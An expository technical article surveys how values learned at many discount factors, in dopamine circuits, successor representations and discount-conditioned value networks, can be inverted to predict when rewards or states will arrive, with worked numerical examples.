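The fitted equation predicted 81% of the variance in held-out dopamine release and 69% of the variance in the firing of midbrain neurons that project to the accumbens. Adding further derivatives didn't help, and fixing γ at 1 made the predictions much worse. Fitting the neurons' firing gave γ = 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 from the odour task. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) presents the finding as support for the prediction-error account of dopamine, which has recently come under scrutiny.

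The agreement with the odour task is impressive because the two methods have so little in common, but it is fragile because γ comes from the ratio between the positive and negative parts of the circuit's response. If those parts were a tenth of a second apart, γ = 0.53 per second would correspond to a ratio of 0.94, and γ = 0.9 to a ratio of 0.99. A 5% error in the ratio would therefore be as large as the whole gap between the Harvard and Lisbon estimates.

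The researchers repeated the stimulation in the dorsal striatum, measuring dopamine in the region they stimulated. Both dorsal regions showed the same kind of response as the accumbens, but with discount factors closer to 1. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and it is the opposite of the ordering in rats.

### Do discounts belong to cells, regions or tasks?

The best evidence that the discount factor is a property of the cell is still that a mouse neuron's rank among its neighbours partly carries over from the odour task to the virtual track. The stimulation result adds a plausible mechanism, since the balance of excitation and inhibition reaching a neuron could set its discount factor whatever the animal is doing. But 0.53 is an estimate for the sampled neurons together, and the experiment was not designed to test whether each neuron has its own balance, and so its own γ.

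Brain region clearly affects neurons' horizons in the rats, and seems to in the monkeys, but it shifts the distribution without determining any one neuron's horizon. Some human imaging studies have suggested that the ventral striatum discounts especially steeply, and Mohebi and colleagues and Enomoto and colleagues both acknowledge imaging results that conflict with their own gradients. But Mohebi and colleagues can cite a large body of work in which the ventral striatum helps animals work for delayed rewards and avoid impulsive choices.

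Mohebi and colleagues also offer an explanation that could reconcile the rat gradient with the stimulation result. Suppose every region applies the same discount factor each time its state changes, and the state changes more often in the dorsolateral striatum because it deals with quick movements. With γ = 0.9 per change, one change per second gives a discount of 0.9 per second, and five give 0.59. A cue three seconds before a reward would then evoke a weaker response in the faster region, even with the same γ. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's comparison of one long state with ten short ones also depended on the number of state changes. Artificial stimulation bypasses the region's own state changes, so its effects needn't show the gradient.

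If that is right, the discount per second depends partly on the task, which determines how often states change. The monkeys' discount factors are per trial, so they can't be compared with the mouse figures without the timing of the trials. A γ of 0.66 per trial is 0.92 per second if a trial takes five seconds and 0.81 if it takes two. Taken together, the studies most likely mean that a neuron's position in the order of horizons is largely a property of the cell, that horizons tend to be longer in some regions than in others, and that their length in seconds depends on the task. Recording the same neurons during stimulation and in two tasks with different delays would test this.

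### Combining horizons across regions

Estimating a reward's delay requires comparing values with different discount factors, so if one brain region represents short horizons and another represents long ones, a later circuit would need to receive signals from both. In principle, three regional values are enough to find the delay of a single reward. Applying the two-discount formula to the 2-second and 10-second values of the 75% tone gives a delay of 3.2 seconds until the pellet, close to the true 3.1. The 10-second and 1,000-second values give 36 seconds, because the 1,000-second value mostly reflects pellets from later trials. The later circuit would need some way to select the pair that gives the accurate delay.

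It would also have to correct for each region's gain, much as Mohebi and colleagues did. They scaled each region's signal by its response to an unexpected pellet because raw brightness isn't comparable across sites. The regions may also predict different things, since each receives different input from the cortex. If the dorsolateral value described the outcome of a movement and the ventral value described the whole session, the two would not form a bank.

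The monkey data give some reason to think that the horizons mix early. Enomoto and colleagues also analysed 292 presumed output neurons in the dorsal striatum, recorded in the same task. Roughly equal numbers had short, intermediate and long horizons, with average discount factors near 0.05, 0.6 and 0.95 in one part of the dorsal striatum and similar averages in the other. Horizons did not vary with depth. A circuit reading just one of these parts would have access to many discount factors. But in the caudate nucleus, the more medial part, neurons whose firing rose with value tended to have longer horizons than neurons whose firing fell. The circuit would have to handle these two groups separately to avoid confusing a neuron's horizon with the sign of its response to value.

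Anatomical studies give mixed hints about whether each brain region has its own bank of discount factors or one bank is divided between regions. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) recorded and labelled individual neurons and found that information about reward and behaviour is spread unequally across dopamine populations. *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025) argues that some dopamine neurons with widely spreading axons guide value learning across the whole striatum. Such a neuron would carry its own discount factor into several regions, which would favour a bank within each region.

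The network that Mohebi and colleagues built, though, combines horizons without explicitly calculating when the pellet will come. All three groups project to one set of units that controls whether the agent pokes for food, and training sums their estimates of how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. A simple sum could also account for the ventral striatum's role in patience. Suppose an animal averages values with time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds and must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after 12 seconds. The delayed reward is worth 1.29, so the animal waits. Without the longest horizon, the delayed reward is worth 0.46, so the animal takes the immediate reward.

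Mohebi and colleagues leave open how the brain arbitrates between the regions, but they ask whether people and animals grow more impatient as a reward draws near because short-horizon regions gradually become involved. A weighted sum that includes those regions would produce this effect, since a reward contributes almost nothing to a 2-second value until it is a few seconds away. Recordings of dopamine release alone can't establish whether the animal also compares the regions to work out a delay. Testing that would require altering one region's value while holding the weighted sum constant, the same kind of test as for the simulated maze agent.

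## Forecasting when a state will be reached from successor representations

Values learned at many discount factors can be used to predict when reward will come. The same calculation can predict when an agent will reach any state, rewarded or not, if the agent learns discounted counts of its visits to each state. The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table of these counts.

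### A table of discounted visits

Let T be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's policy, so that T^n holds the probabilities of being in each state n steps later. The successor representation M adds these matrices up with discounting:

M = Σ γ^n T^n = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)^(−1)

The last form holds because multiplying the series by I − γT cancels every term except I. The entry M(s, g) is the expected number of visits to g starting from s, where a visit after n steps counts as γ^n and the present is step 0.

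If the agent receives a reward R(g) for each step it spends in g, its value is

V(s) = Σ M(s, g) R(g)

where the sum runs over all states g. In the four-state corridor at γ = 0.9, the row of M for state A is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. With a reward of 1 in D, A has a value of 0.729. If the reward moves to B, the agent can work out that A is now worth 0.9 without walking the corridor again, which an agent that stored only values couldn't do.

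The agent doesn't need to know T to learn M. As Momennejad (2024) explains in *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines*, temporal-difference learning can update a whole row at each step:

M(s) ← M(s) + α(1_s + γM(s′) − M(s))

M(s) is the table's row for state s, and 1_s is a list with a 1 in the position of s and zeros elsewhere. Each column of the table learns independently, as if its own state gave a reward of 1 and all other states gave none. An agent with a thousand states therefore learns a thousand values for each state, all with the same discount factor.

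A single entry, like a single value, does not determine timing. Suppose M(s, g) is 0.349 at γ = 0.9. The agent may be certain to reach g in 10 steps, or it may have a 39% chance of reaching g on the next step and no chance after that. At γ = 0.5, the entry is 0.001 in the first case and 0.194 in the second.

Comparing entries can even put two states in the wrong order of arrival. If the agent is certain to visit X after 10 steps and has a 30% chance of visiting Y on the next step, the entries at γ = 0.9 are 0.349 for X and 0.27 for Y, so X has the larger entry although the agent would reach it later.

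### From many tables to a probability at each step

Write p_n for the probability that the agent is in g after n steps. Then

M(s, g) = Σ γ^n p_n

which is the definition of a value with probabilities in place of rewards. Entries for the same s and g at many discount factors can therefore be inverted in the same way as a bank of values, and the result is the probability of being in g at each future step. Noise causes the same trouble, because the matrix of powers of γ is just as ill-conditioned.

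But a decoder can use constraints on probabilities that rewards need not satisfy. Each p_n lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the states at each step sum to 1, provided the end of the episode counts as a state. Tano and colleagues used a similar constraint when they rescaled the probabilities of different reward sizes.

The decoded probabilities also give the reward schedule. The expected reward at step n is the sum, over all states, of the probability of being in that state at step n times its reward. One bank of successor representations can predict the timing of any set of rewards, including rewards the agent has only been told about.

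### The time of the first visit

The probability of being in g at step n isn't the probability of arriving at step n, because the agent may have arrived earlier and stayed, or left and come back. Let τ be the time of the first visit. Before τ the agent makes no visits to g, so nothing is added to M(s, g). From τ onward, the agent's expected visits are the same as if it had started in g, except that all of them are discounted by a further γ^τ. Therefore

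M(s, g) = E[γ^τ] × M(g, g), or M(s, g)/M(g, g) = E[γ^τ]

If the agent never reaches g, γ^τ counts as zero.

For example, suppose an agent goes round a loop of four states forever and g is two steps ahead of state s. Starting from s, the agent visits g after 2, 6, 10 steps and so on. M(s, g) is 2.36 at γ = 0.9 and 24.87 at γ = 0.99, and from these entries the two-discount formula gives a delay of 24.7 steps instead of 2. Dividing each entry by M(g, g) first gives 0.81 and 0.98, from which the formula returns the correct delay.

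E[γ^τ] equals Σ γ^n P(τ = n), so inverting a bank of these ratios gives the probability of first arriving at each step. As γ approaches 1, the ratio approaches the probability of ever arriving. Estimating a single arrival time from two ratios is less reliable when the arrival time is uncertain. If the agent has a 10% chance of reaching g on every step, it takes 10 steps on average. The two-discount formula gives 6.8 steps with γ = 0.9 and 0.99, because early arrivals count more in both ratios, and 9.5 steps with γ = 0.99 and 0.999.

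### Recovering order and distance

In *Predicting the Future with Multi-scale Successor Representations*, Momennejad and Howard (2018) proposed learning several successor representations with different discount factors to recover the order of future states and the distance to a goal. They were concerned with navigation, where animals and robots need both.

The complete table at a single discount factor already contains this information. Rearranging the definition of M gives T = (I − M^(−1))/γ, and the powers of T give the probability of every state at every step. This inversion is far less sensitive to noise than inverting a bank. At γ = 0.9, small errors in M cause errors in T at most about four times as large, measuring each by the largest total error in any row. But the agent needs every row of the table, including those for distant states, and must invert a matrix with as many rows as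 there are states. Momennejad and Howard wanted a calculation that uses only the current state's row at several discount factors.

Their method is based on how an entry changes with the discount factor. The table shows M(s, g) for a goal that the agent will certainly visit once. The discount factors are chosen so that the horizon, measured as −1/ln γ, doubles with each row.

| Horizon (steps) | Discount factor | Goal 5 steps away | Goal 20 steps away |
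|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.670 | 0.135 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 0.951 | 0.779 | 0.368 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 0.882 | 0.607 |
| 80 | 0.988 | 0.939 | 0.779 |

The entry for the nearer goal rises most when the horizon doubles from 2.5 to 5 steps and from 5 to 10, by 0.23 and 0.24. The entry for the farther goal rises by the same amounts when the horizon doubles from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 40. In general, an entry γ^n rises fastest, per doubling of the horizon, when the horizon equals the distance n. If the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the goal, every entry in the column shrinks to 39% of its size, but the steepest rise stays at the same horizon, so the distance is no longer confused with the probability.

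Momennejad and Howard show that the set of successor representations across discount factors is the Laplace transform of the sequence of expected future states. Post's formula, a linear operation that estimates the derivative, can invert this transform. They describe the result as a coarse estimate of when the agent will be in the goal state, and compare it with neurons in the bat hippocampus that fire at a particular distance from a goal. An entry at one discount factor falls steadily with distance, whereas after inversion each unit responds most at one distance. The match with the bat neurons is qualitative, and other ways of computing distance would also predict such cells.

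### A compressed timeline

The timeline that Tiganj and colleagues built from a fading memory also predicts which events will follow and when, but the agent learns it without temporal-difference learning. A stimulus excites a set of units that decay at different rates. Fixed weights from Post's formula convert their activity into that of a second set of units, which fire one after another, so the active unit indicates how long ago the stimulus occurred. A later event strengthens the connections between itself and the units active at that moment. The next time the stimulus appears, the strengths of its connections at each delay form a prediction of what will follow.

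The units' preferred delays are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If each delay is 10% longer than the one before, 74 units cover delays from 1 to 1,000 steps, while spacing the delays one step apart would take 1,000 units. As usual with Post's formula, predictions blur in proportion to how far ahead they are. In one simulation, one option led to reward after 5 time units and another after 10. When Tiganj and colleagues made every interval four times longer, the predicted curves were the same except stretched by a factor of four.

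Their argument for this property is that an agent with one discount factor changes its preference when only the units of time change. With γ = 0.9, it prefers $1.20 after two steps to $1 after one. If each step is divided into 100, the delays become 200 and 100 steps, and it prefers the $1 even to $30,000. Summing over the compressed timeline instead gives a value that falls as 1/t, so doubling a delay halves the value whatever the units.

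An agent can also apply a time limit to the timeline before adding it up. In another of their simulations, one option was neutral and the other led to a bad outcome after 10 time units and a larger good one after 20. The second option is better only if the agent can wait long enough. Here the predicted times would directly affect the choice, unlike in the hyperbolic agents.

The timeline and the successor representation fail in different circumstances. Suppose someone has often travelled from the office to the station and, on other days, from the station to the airport, but has never made the whole journey. Temporal-difference learning links the office to the airport because it updates the office's row from the station's row. The timeline does not, because the office was never in memory when the airport appeared. Tiganj and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs to sample whole sequences,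 which can be much slower. But it can link events across a silent delay without a separate state for each moment of the delay, whereas temporal-difference learning needs those states.

The connections record how often two events occur together at a given delay. Predicting the second event from the first requires dividing that frequency by how often the first occurs. Tiganj and colleagues' formula instead divides by a sum over possible earlier events, which gives the probability that the first event came before, given that the second occurred. If a bell always comes before food but food follows only half the bells, the predicted probability of food after a bell should be 0.5, but this formula gives 1.

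### Updating a forecast without inverting it

Howard, Esfahani and colleagues (2023), in *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds*, represent both the remembered past and the predicted future as Laplace transforms. Depending on how the learned associations are normalised, they give either a Laplace successor representation, which describes what follows each event, or a predecessor representation, which describes what came before it.

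This form lets the agent count down to an event without computing the delay. An event n steps ahead has the entry γ^n, so the agent only has to divide the entry by γ after each step. For an event 10 steps away, the entry at γ = 0.9 rises from 0.349 to 0.478 (0.9^7) after three steps, and the entries at all the other discount factors now also correspond to a delay of 7. The agent needs the inverse transform only to read out a time. Howard and colleagues pair each population that holds a transform with a second population that approximates its inverse.

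Dividing by γ also enlarges errors. At γ = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the entry grows to 0.08 after three steps and to about 10 after ten. Howard and colleagues say that this exponential growth makes the future harder to implement in a neural circuit than the past. One solution they cite is a network whose activity can only represent an event at one definite time. This prevents errors from building up, but the network can't represent an event that is equally likely to happen in 2 seconds or in 10.

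On a logarithmic scale, the pattern of activity across neurons shifts as the event approaches but keeps its shape. It shifts faster when the event is close, since the logarithm changes by 0.69 between 2 seconds and 1 second away, and by 0.11 between 10 and 9 seconds away. Howard and colleagues assume that each event occurs at most once per trial, so M(g, g) is 1 and the time of an event is also the time of its first occurrence. This assumption would have to be relaxed for an animal that goes back and forth between the same places.

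### Predictive scales in the human brain

If the brain holds successor representations with several horizons, activity in some regions should reflect places further along a route than activity in others. Brunec and Momennejad, in *Predictive Representations in Hippocampal and Prefrontal Hierarchies*, tested this on existing brain scans of people navigating a virtual Toronto, on routes that could be kilometres long. In one condition, people found their way to a known goal from memory. In the other, they followed a GPS arrow through an unfamiliar part of the city without knowing the goal.

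For each point on a route, they compared the pattern of brain activity with a weighted sum of the patterns at later points, using a different discount factor for each horizon. According to Momennejad, the horizon was about 25 metres in the posterior hippocampus, 100 to 300 metres in the anterior hippocampus and orbitofrontal regions, and up to a kilometre in the anterior prefrontal cortex. The longest horizon appeared only when people navigated to a known goal. The shorter ones appeared with or without a known goal, and people could have seen that far ahead on the screen.

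These results fit a multi-scale successor representation, but a region whose activity changes slowly would also resemble its own activity further along the route. The difference between the two conditions is some evidence against this explanation, since how slowly activity changes shouldn't depend on having a goal. But the conditions also differed in how well people knew the area, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction.

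A later experiment separated the order of places from the places themselves. Tarder-Stoll, Baldassano and Aly (2024), in *The brain hierarchically represents the past and future during multistep anticipation*, taught people pairs of sequences that contained the same virtual environments in different orders. During scanning, people anticipated environments several steps ahead in a cued sequence. The hippocampus represented nearby environments more strongly than distant ones, in both directions, in the cued sequence but not in the other. More anterior regions represented events further into both the past and the future. People also took longer to anticipate distant environments, and stronger hippocampal suppression of those environments was associated with a larger delay. This links the representation to behaviour, although slower answers don't show that people compute the number of steps by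 comparing scales.

Momennejad describes a model of the rodent hippocampus in which place fields, the areas of an environment where particular neurons fire, get larger along its length. The model's designers argue that without this orderly layout, the larger fields would mix different scales. To forecast an arrival time, the brain would have to compare regions along the hippocampus, as with dopamine in the striatum.

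### Sampling future states

A table is impossible when states are camera images or the joint positions of a robot. Since 2020 researchers have instead trained generative models that draw examples of future states. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020) introduced the γ-model, which later work also calls a geometric horizon model. It samples from the successor representation scaled by 1 − γ, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

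m(g | s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(n−1) p_n, starting from n = 1

Drawing a sample is the same as choosing a random delay, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, and reporting where the agent is after that delay. At γ = 0.9, the average delay is 10 steps, but about 5% of samples come from more than 28 steps ahead.

As in temporal-difference learning, the model is trained partly on its own predictions. With probability 1 − γ the target is the actual next state, and otherwise it is a sample the model generates starting from the next state. At γ = 0.99, 99% of the targets come from the model, so its errors feed back into its training. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier kinds of generative model struggled with this objective, especially at large discount factors. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) learns the distribution with flows,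 which turn random noise into a sample by moving it gradually along learned directions.

A sample from these models shows a future state but not when the agent will reach it. If an agent's model often produces pictures of an open door, the door may be close, or the agent may expect to spend a long time beside it. Estimating when the agent will reach the door requires models at several discount factors, and counting samples is a noisy way to compare them. Suppose the agent will pass a state exactly once, after 10 steps. In 1,000 samples from each model, about 39 will show that state at γ = 0.9 and about 9 at γ = 0.99. Chance variation in these counts gives a typical error of about 4 steps in the decoded delay, not counting any error in the models themselves.

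These models start counting at the next step, so an agent has to compute M(g, g) as 1 + γm(g | g)/(1 − γ) before using the first-arrival identity. If g is a region, such as "near the door", there is no single M(g, g), because what happens next can depend on where the agent enters it.

*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) trains flows at several timescales together and penalises inconsistency between horizons, which improves long-horizon predictions. Predictions at different horizons should be consistent because a long jump is a chain of short ones. For example, a model with γ = 0.9 can be sampled at γ = 0.99 by drawing a state, stopping there with probability 0.1, and otherwise repeating from that state. The training is meant to improve planning, but it could also help a decoder, because inversion magnifies the errors that differ from one discount factor to the next.

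A model could predict arrival times more directly. When it learns from a recorded trajectory, the trainer picks the delay and could train the model to output it along with the state. The temporal-difference version would add 1 to the delay of each sample it takes from the next state. The model would then estimate the joint distribution of states and delays without any inversion.

The 2026 paper on imagining goals points out that one can train such a model by ordinary supervised learning on the trajectories in a dataset, but that in practice the trajectories are cut short and come from several policies. With trajectories of 200 steps and γ = 0.99, 13% of the delays would fall beyond the end. The model also describes the average behaviour of the policies that collected the data. If half of them reach the door in 5 steps and half in 50, its forecast has two peaks, and an agent that always goes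 straight to the door should ignore the second.

### Forecasts for one policy

T depends on the agent's policy, so every forecast in this section assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did while learning. If the policy or the environment changes, the table becomes out of date. Suppose the agent in the four-state corridor finds a detour between C and D that adds 5 steps, but hasn't been back to A since. Its update corrects the row for C, while the row for A still puts D three steps away. The row for A has this error at every discount factor, so its entries are consistent with each other and a decoder can't detect the error from them.

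People seem to make errors of this kind. In experiments that Momennejad reviews, participants learned a set of routes and then learned, without returning to the start, that either the rewards or the connections had changed partway along. They adapted to both changes, but less accurately and more slowly when the connections had changed. An agent that plans step by step from a model of single transitions should handle both changes equally well, whereas one that stores a successor representation and can revise it only by replaying old experience should have more trouble with changed connections, as the participants did. In a brain-imaging version, people made more mistakes the more their brain activity for a starting state still resembled their activity for a state that no longer followed it.

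Momennejad and Howard suggest that an agent might store a different policy at each scale, so that it could switch policies as its time horizon changes. This would make planning more flexible, but decoding requires the entries at all scales to come from the same policy. If reaching the goal takes 20 steps under the policy at γ = 0.5 and 2 steps under the policy at γ = 0.9, the two-discount formula gives about 23 steps, which is wrong for both policies.

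## Value networks that take the discount as an input

A bank of values covers only the discount factors its designer chose in advance. The Atari agents that Fedus and colleagues built have ten output heads, one for each discount factor, and getting the value at an eleventh requires further training. If a single network instead takes the discount factor γ as an input along with the state, you can query it at any discount factor after training. Its values are more reliable at some discount factors than at others, and small errors in them can shift a decoded reward time by several steps.

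### Separate predictions on a robot

Psychologists use the word "nexting" for the way people and animals constantly predict what will happen to them next. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, gave a simple version of this ability to the Critterbot, the robot that also ran Horde. The robot followed the wall of a two-metre pen, taking about 40 seconds per loop, and updated 2,160 predictions every tenth of a second. Of these, 212 were for its 53 sensors, each at discount factors of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875, or effective horizons of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. The rest were for parts of the robot's description of its state, at the same four horizons.

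Each prediction was a weighted sum of the same 6,065 features but had its own weights, and there were about 13 million weights in all. One round of updates took 55 milliseconds on a laptop, and most of the learning happened within 30 minutes. A light sensor's reading peaked whenever the robot passed a lamp, and the learned 8-second prediction rose before the peak and fell before the light faded. By the end of the run of over three hours, its error was close to that of the best possible weights, calculated afterwards from the recorded data. The predictions got worse for a while when the robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors.

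Values learned with separate weights for each discount factor can still be consistent. The best weights minimise the squared error from the observed return, and least-squares weights depend linearly on their targets. Since the return is a sum of later readings weighted by powers of γ, the best prediction at any γ is the same weighted sum of the best linear forecasts of those readings. The best predictions at all four discount factors therefore share one schedule of forecasts, as decoding requires. However, each new horizon needs another 6,065 weights per signal and more experience to train them.

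### One network for every horizon

Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2019), in *Gamma-Nets*, replaced the separate predictors with one network, V(s, γ), which they call a Γ-net. They adapted the idea from networks that take a goal as an input. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the prediction error for any discount factor γ_k is

δ_k = r + γ_k V(s′, γ_k) − V(s, γ_k)

One transition provides a target for every discount factor. At each step the learner picks a set of discount factors, computes an error for each, and updates the network with all the errors.

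The form of the input matters because the value changes unevenly with γ. Discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99 are nearly equal, but their horizons are 50 and 100 steps. Supplying the horizon 1/(1−γ) instead of γ spreads out the long horizons and squeezes together the short ones. Sherstan and colleagues generally got the best results by supplying both γ and the horizon.

Choosing which discount factors to train on has the same problem. If the learner draws γ evenly between 0 and 0.99, 91% of its draws have horizons shorter than 10 steps, compared with 9% if it draws the horizon evenly between 1 and 100 steps. The Atari tests used a reasonable compromise, with eight discount factors in each update: the two ends of the range, three drawn evenly in γ and three drawn evenly in the horizon.

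The last problem is that values at different discounts can differ greatly in scale. For a reward of 1 on every step, the value is 1 at γ = 0 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A 10% error gives a squared error of 0.01 at γ = 0 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so training would mostly reduce errors at long horizons. Sherstan and colleagues multiplied each prediction error by 1 − γ, which makes both squared errors 0.01.

This correction suits steady rewards better than rare ones. A single reward of 1 is worth at most 1 at every discount factor, so its values don't need scaling down, but the correction still shrinks errors at γ = 0.99 a hundredfold. On *Centipede*, the correction reduced the error, most of all at long horizons. In the other Atari games, it generally helped at short horizons but hurt at the middle and long horizons that a decoder needs to locate distant rewards.

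### Accuracy inside the trained range

In one test, a person used a joystick to steer a robot arm around a wire maze for about 12 minutes, while a Γ-net learned to predict sensor signals such as the speed of the shoulder joint. The table compares the Γ-net's total error over the recording with that of predictors that each learned a single discount factor.

| Effective horizon | Separate predictor | Γ-net |
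|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1124 | 1025 |
| 30 steps (γ = 0.967) | 822 | 602 |
| 60 steps (γ = 0.983) | 440 | 379 |
| 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 253 | 273 |

The Γ-net was better at three of the four horizons and 8% worse at the longest. However, the predictors were tested on the recording they had trained on, so the errors don't show how well they would predict new movements.

In stricter tests on Atari games, Sherstan and colleagues trained Γ-nets on 20 million frames of play from agents that had already learned to play. They kept the agents' policies fixed, so the values at every discount factor were for the same behaviour. To estimate the true values on *Centipede*, they saved 269 positions and had the agent play on from each one 1,000 times. They then compared a Γ-net at horizons from 1 to 100 steps with networks each trained on a single horizon, and report that using one network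 for all horizons lost only a little accuracy. But they scaled the errors at each horizon by the largest error at that horizon, so the results rank the methods without giving the size of the errors, which affects a decoder's accuracy.

They also noticed that some networks reached a low squared error by predicting nearly the same value for every position, so they checked that the predictions rose and fell with the true values before comparing errors.

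Sherstan and colleagues also estimated values at other horizons, such as 15 and 30 steps, by interpolating between the separate networks for the nearest horizons on either side. This was more accurate than querying the Γ-net, probably because the separate networks were more accurate to begin with. They concluded that an agent that needs many predictions as inputs may work better with several fixed heads, although a Γ-net might serve the same purpose with fewer weights.

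Neither method gives a decoder as much new information as the number of available horizons suggests. An interpolated value is an average of two values the decoder already has, and interpolating adds its own error. For a reward of 1 after 10 steps, interpolating halfway between horizons of 10 and 20 steps gives 0.474, but the true value is 0.502. A Γ-net could supply a thousand values for one state, but they would all come from the same weights and share many of the same errors, so averaging them would remove little of the error.

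The Γ-net in the Atari tests takes as input the features that the playing agent computes from the screen. The agent learned to play before the Γ-net existed and never receives its output, so the Γ-net's success shows that these features contain information about rewards at many horizons, but not that the agent uses it.

### Queries close to γ = 1

Sherstan and colleagues claim accuracy only for horizons within the training range, and none of their tests went beyond 100 steps. A reward of 10 that lies 1,000 steps ahead has a value of 0.0004 at γ = 0.99 and 3.7 at γ = 0.999. A network trained only up to γ = 0.99 has had almost no evidence of this reward, even if its values there are accurate, so its output at γ = 0.999 is a guess.

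A result in *AdaGamma* (2026) limits how far the values at two discount factors can differ under one policy. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and without the bonus for random actions that the theorem also covers, the limit is

|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

which equals the difference between the two effective horizons. It is 0.5 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.6, but 900 for 0.99 and 0.999. A query just above the training range in γ can therefore be far outside it in terms of value.

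Interpolation is safer than extrapolation because the values on either side limit what the value in between can be. Suppose the values are 0.36 at γ = 0.95 and 0.82 at γ = 0.99, which fit a reward of 1 after 20 steps. If no reward is negative, the value at γ = 0.97 must be between 0.36 and 0.54. At γ = 0.999 it must be at least 0.98, but it could be far higher if there are also much later rewards.

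Bootstrapping increases value errors at long horizons, even when training includes those horizons. The training target for each value includes the next state's value, so errors in the same direction add up. An error of 0.01 at every step adds up to 0.1 at γ = 0.9, 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999. If training left out a discount factor, no update compared V(s, γ) with V(s′, γ) at that γ, so nothing has forced the two to be consistent.

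The same difficulty occurs in generative models of future states. *Temporal Difference Flows* tests models in a maze at horizons of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. Some methods became much less accurate as the horizon grew, while others stayed about as accurate. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* describes a single model that takes the policy and the discount factor as inputs. Training it across many horizons was hard because the targets vary more at longer horizons, which lowers accuracy and can make learning unstable. The penalty for inconsistency between horizons is meant to help, but it trains the model's long-horizon predictions on its own shorter-horizon ones, whose errors can accumulate.

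Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, lengthened the horizon without moving γ closer to 1. Their agent, GITA, learns to reach goals from recorded data and receives a reward of −1 per step until it arrives. The value of a goal d steps away is −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), which barely changes with distance when d is large. At γ = 0.99, the value is −99.34 at 500 steps and −99.41 at 510, so a small error in the network's estimate hides the difference.

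GITA treats k steps as one, applies a single discount to the whole jump, and gives the network k as an input. With k = 10, the two values become −39.5 and −40.1, which are much easier to tell apart. The effective discount per original step is γ^(1/k), or about 0.999 here, but learning needs only a tenth as many updates to carry information back from the goal. However, the network can't distinguish goals only a few steps apart, so a distance computed from its values would be uncertain by up to about k steps.

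Dutenhefner and colleagues trained on random values of k, most of them small, so that one network covered many scales. When they kept the random jumps but removed k from the input, success rates fell more than in any other variant they tried. In the largest PointMaze environment, success fell from 82% to 40% on one dataset but stayed about the same on another. So the network needs to know which scale applies, as well as seeing many scales in training. They measured how often the agent reaches its goal, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate the values are at rarely sampled scales.

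A policy can also fail to generalise to longer distances. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a policy can be optimal for every goal within a certain distance and still choose badly for goals just beyond it. The proof concerns distance to a goal rather than γ, but a value at a long horizon depends on what the policy does at longer distances.

### Which policy a query describes

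Sherstan and colleagues kept the policy fixed, so changing γ in a Γ-net changes only how rewards are weighted. If an agent also chooses its actions according to the discount input, changing γ can change its behaviour too.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark. Its network receives an index from 0 to 31 as a one-hot vector. Each index stands for a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999 and a weight on an extra reward for novelty. The policies that explore most have the lower discount factors. At the start of each episode, a separate controller picks an index, favouring those that have recently led to high game scores.

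Adding a family of discount factors and the controller to R2D2, an earlier agent, without any novelty reward raised the number of games in which it beat the human score from 52 to 54. R2D2 with a fixed γ of 0.9999 could beat the human score on *Skiing*, where the reward comes only at the end of the run, but using that discount factor on every game made learning very unstable. Even with the controller, Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score on *Skiing*.

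These 32 discount factors don't form a bank, mainly because each index learns the value of its own best policy. In *Skiing*, a missed gate adds a penalty that arrives at the end of the run. If the end is 1,000 steps away, that penalty is discounted to 0.004% of its size at γ = 0.99 and 90% at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.99 the agent has little reason to aim for the gates, so the value learned there may describe a run that the agent would never make at γ = 0.9999. The network also has no input for a discount factor between two of the 32, and the inputs for neighbouring discount factors are no more similar than those for distant ones.

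A network that takes γ as a numeric input has the same problem if it learns optimal values. In the first of Samiei and colleagues' forks, the optimal value is 10 at γ = 0.4 and 12.5 at γ = 0.5, but the two values belong to different branches. A network trained at these two discount factors that interpolates linearly between them gives 11.25 at γ = 0.45, more than either branch is worth there.

### How an error moves the decoded time

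Suppose a Γ-net gives a sound value at γ = 0.95 but a value 10% too high at γ = 0.99. By the two-discount formula, the decoded delay is too long by

ln(1.1) / ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.0953 / 0.0412 = 2.3 steps

If the value at 0.99 is 10% too high, the decoded delay is 2.3 steps too long, whatever the true delay. A reward 5 steps away seems to be 7.3 steps away, and one 50 steps away seems to be 52.3. The decoded reward size is also about 13% too large. If the value at 0.99 is instead 10% too low, the decoded delay is 2.6 steps too short, so a reward due in two steps appears to lie in the past.

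Only the difference between the errors matters for the delay. If both values were 10% too high, the delay would be correct and only the size would be wrong. This helps somewhat with a Γ-net, whose errors at neighbouring discount factors are probably similar, but the formula is also more sensitive to any remaining difference when the discount factors are close together.

### Checks on the values themselves

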